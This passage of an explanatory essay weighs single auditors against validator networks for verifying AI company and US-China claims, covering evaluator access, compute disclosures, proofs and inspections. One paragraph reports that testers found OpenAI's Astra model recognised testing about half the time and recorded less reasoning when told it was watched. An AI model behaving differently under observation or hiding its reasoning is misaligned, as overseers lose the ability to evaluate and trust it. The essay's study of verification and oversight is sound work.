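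But somebody has to choose them. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from the same month, raises the question of who gets access to the companies' internal chat, and refers to "METR's monopoly on trust". METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. If it evaluated every leading company, a gap in its methods would affect all of them, much as validators that share a model can all make the same mistake. The discussion also warns that nothing will survive without legislation. A company that grants an evaluator access voluntarily can later withdraw it.

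Access also does little good if the evaluator can't act on what it finds. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that they were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Seven teams using the same tests would probably have run into the same problem. Giving the testers the power to delay the release would have made more difference than adding six more teams.

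#### Disclosing how compute is used

Numbers are easier to check than safety. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to slow the arrival of more capable AI. Outsiders can't confirm that a company is doing so unless they know how much of its computing power goes into research.

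Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, its type of chip, who started it, and other details such as the model or data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, and everything else.
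3. It publishes the share of each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it, when serving customers takes 51%.

The random descriptions are a clever check on mislabelling. Suppose a company mislabels capabilities projects that make up 10% of the compute in the other research category. Since projects with more compute are more likely to be drawn, 30 draws have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The reader must still recognise the mislabelling from a description the company wrote.

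Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more. The 6% figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet tried the stronger audit on an uncooperative company.

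Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible compute follows the reported split and checking that there is no other compute. The second task is harder because other compute, like payments that never reached the log, can be missing from the records the auditor sees. For example, a data centre that the company rents through another firm won't appear in the company's own records.

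Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real liability. Directors who might have to answer for the numbers would probably have their own staff check them first. A validator network doesn't create this incentive, since slashing a few validators would hardly worry an AI company's directors.

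#### Where proofs and second opinions fit

Cryptographic checks could take over parts of the auditor's work. When Anthropic announced FlashProve, it suggested that proofs could help auditors, regulators and anyone checking compliance with pacing rules, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). How much they could help depends on the claim:

| The company's claim | What proofs, hashes or recomputation can establish | What the auditor still has to judge |
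|---|---|---|
| Customers get the model that evaluators tested | Whether sampled replies came from that model | Whether the tests were any good |
| One data centre spent half its time serving customers | How much work the logged requests required | Whether the requests came from real customers |
| Capabilities research took 20% of all compute | Whether anyone altered the logs after handing over their hashes | Which projects count, and whether any data centres are missing |
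| The safeguards are adequate | Very little | Almost everything |

Several auditors would be most useful for the third claim. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define and has many borderline cases. Two firms could classify the same random sample without seeing each other's answers, and a regulator could examine the projects they classified differently. If they disagreed about a tenth of the compute, the public would know that a reported 20% was only approximate. This gives some of the benefit of a panel while only two firms see the secrets, and each firm remains answerable for its own work.

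### Agreements between rival states

The United States and China have no court or regulator that both would trust to audit their AI programmes. Asked whether the US would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the assurance dilemma, the problem of how a country can know that a rival is keeping its word. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how well the parties can verify it.

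Voting doesn't help when there are only two parties, because a majority requires both of them. If friendly countries were added to the panel, the two parties would argue about which side those countries favoured. Each side has to be able to convince itself, which makes this the best case for decentralised checks and also the hardest to put into practice.

#### What the two sides could check

Arms inspectors have traditionally measured something physical. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, so inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable signal. A model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or obey an order it should refuse.

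This objection is strong against a treaty about how models behave, but weaker against one about how countries use their chips, because chips are physical objects that consume power and send data along cables. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of narrower claims. One is that certain chips are running existing models (inference) rather than training new ones. Another is that the model on those chips is one that has passed agreed tests.

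Inspectors could test both claims by repeating a sample of the work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describe most of the parts. In outline, with China checking an American data centre:

1. The US declares the data centre, its chips and the models that may run on them, and commits to each model's weights.
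2. Devices called network taps record the data entering and leaving the servers. China receives hashes of the records, and the US keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, China chooses some of the records at random. The hashes would reveal any substitution.
4. The US enters the chosen records into a secure computer that both sides have examined. The computer runs the permitted model on the recorded inputs, compares the outputs, and reports only the result, in a format agreed beforehand.
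5. Inspectors estimate how much work all the recorded requests needed and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

American inspectors would do the same in China. If one output in a thousand came from a forbidden model and every such output failed the comparison, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In practice, the inspectors have to allow a margin for rounding, and a cheat can try to stay within it.

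Step 5 matters because a chip could answer permitted requests for an hour and spend the rest of the day on secret training. For example, 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the recorded requests needed 228,000, the remaining 12,000 are unexplained, enough for 500 chips to work all day on something else.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a design in which the only components both sides must trust are simple analogue parts that both can inspect. Everything else relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Hardware attestation would be much easier, but it would require China to trust an American chip maker.

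Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the recomputation in step 4. The US would prove that a permitted model produced each chosen output, and China could check the proof on its own computers. With FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proofs for one request in 10,000 would add only about 0.7% to the total GPU time. But the proofs would have to handle much longer texts than FlashProve can. They also wouldn't account for the chips' remaining time, so the inspectors would still need step 5.

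Engineers are already building parts of such a system. Amodo, a hardware company, is preparing a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR token comparison on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs test racks that a government-funded team tries to defeat. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so its findings are better evidence than a developer's own demonstration.

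#### Chips that nobody declared

Network taps can't record traffic at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies have estimated hidden assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of about 15%. Its author expects chips to be easier to count, but doubts that anyone could be sure that China had not moved 5% of its compute to secret sites.

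The gaps add up. If a country has a million chips and hides 50,000, inspectors see 950,000. If they can't explain 5% of the work on those, the equivalent of another 47,500 chips could be doing forbidden work. The country could then have almost 10% of its compute outside the agreement, even though every inspection had met its target.

The same analysis concludes that the current prototypes would hardly slow training. Tighter checks would probably gain at least a year, for example if inspectors could account for more than 95% of the computation on declared servers. The author first said it was unclear whether anyone could build these checks at short notice, but later added that it seemed feasible.

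One reply is to count chips from the factory onwards. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Critics called this a global panopticon. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the rules for addictive medicines, which also cover factories and pharmacies and haven't made the medicines expensive. Under Plan A, the chips would eventually contain software that lets either China or the US stop them at any time. That would deter cheating, but either country could also threaten to stop the chips in an unrelated dispute.

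Registration covers new chips better than those already sold. Amodo therefore wants to combine technical checks with intelligence, audits and whistleblowers. *Additional research for Plan A* says the plan's team is still substantially uncertain about covert projects. A government that signed such an agreement would be accepting some hidden compute, and would have to decide how much to tolerate.

#### Secrets that inspections expose

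Governments have failed to settle that kind of question before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Inspections could help because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

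According to the same article, AI may be harder to inspect because one cluster of chips can serve customers, researchers and the military at once. An inspector who checks the cluster's workload might learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. The task is to "separate the compliance signal from the secret" and let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected and kept.

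The secure computer in step 4 is meant to do this by revealing only an agreed result. But a long series of results might still show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and power data. The other side can also store the results and analyse them years later with better AI. Better analysis therefore helps inspectors catch cheats but also makes each inspection more dangerous for an honest country. According to the article, it is conjecture whether monitoring can separate these two effects against a determined state. The parties can reduce the exposure by reporting less often and in less detail, but cheats would then have longer to work unnoticed.

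#### Checking inference alone

The scheme above suits a complete pause in training, because then any training on declared chips breaks the rules. If an agreement allowed training up to some limit, inspectors would have to check the training itself, which is probably harder. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that inference checks could support a coordinated pause but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. If governments develop no other checks, they may be able to verify only a total ban on training, which both countries might refuse to sign.

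Supporters reply that it makes sense to start with inference. One comment under the system overview recommends checking inference first and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. This sequence is reasonable if work on training checks begins now. An audit of a finished model can find dangerous abilities, but it can't prevent the training that produced them.

#### Waiting for the tools

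None of these systems is ready for a treaty. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, tells Shapira in the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify China's side with confidence doesn't exist today. He also calls a formal treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects that only a deadly AI accident would bring the American and Chinese leaders to a deal.

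*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same gap. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on, so each improvement makes an agreement cheaper.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending in inspectors without waiting for the verification tools. They would work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the equipment by hand. This is the single auditor's method with an auditor from each side, and it could start soonest but exposes the most secrets.

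The two governments may not want a binding agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating their AI dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. If so, American auditors could check American companies, and the hardest verification problem would be less urgent. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, still recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Preparing these tools would be a small burden compared with lacking them in an emergency.

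### A procedure for choosing

Someone deciding between an auditor and a network can work through four questions.

1. **Who distrusts whom?** If everyone affected would accept the same auditor, hire that auditor. If only two parties distrust each other, let each run its own check. A network is worth considering when many parties rely on the result and can't agree on whom to trust.
2. **Is the claim mechanical?** If a proof or a repeated calculation can settle it, give the evidence to whoever doubts it, and don't hold a vote. If it needs judgement, choose people who will sign their names to an opinion and can explain it. A second auditor, chosen by someone else, is often a better safeguard than a large anonymous panel.
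3. **What does a wrong verdict cost?** Consider both a false approval and a false refusal, and whether anyone can undo them. A $14 panel makes no sense for a $40 file. For a $50,000 payment the fee hardly matters, and the delay and the exposure of confidential records may matter more.
4. **Do independent validators exist?** Count how many separate failures or bribes it would take to get a false verdict, allowing for anything the validators share. If the answer is one, the network is a single auditor with higher costs, and an actual auditor would at least be easier to sue.
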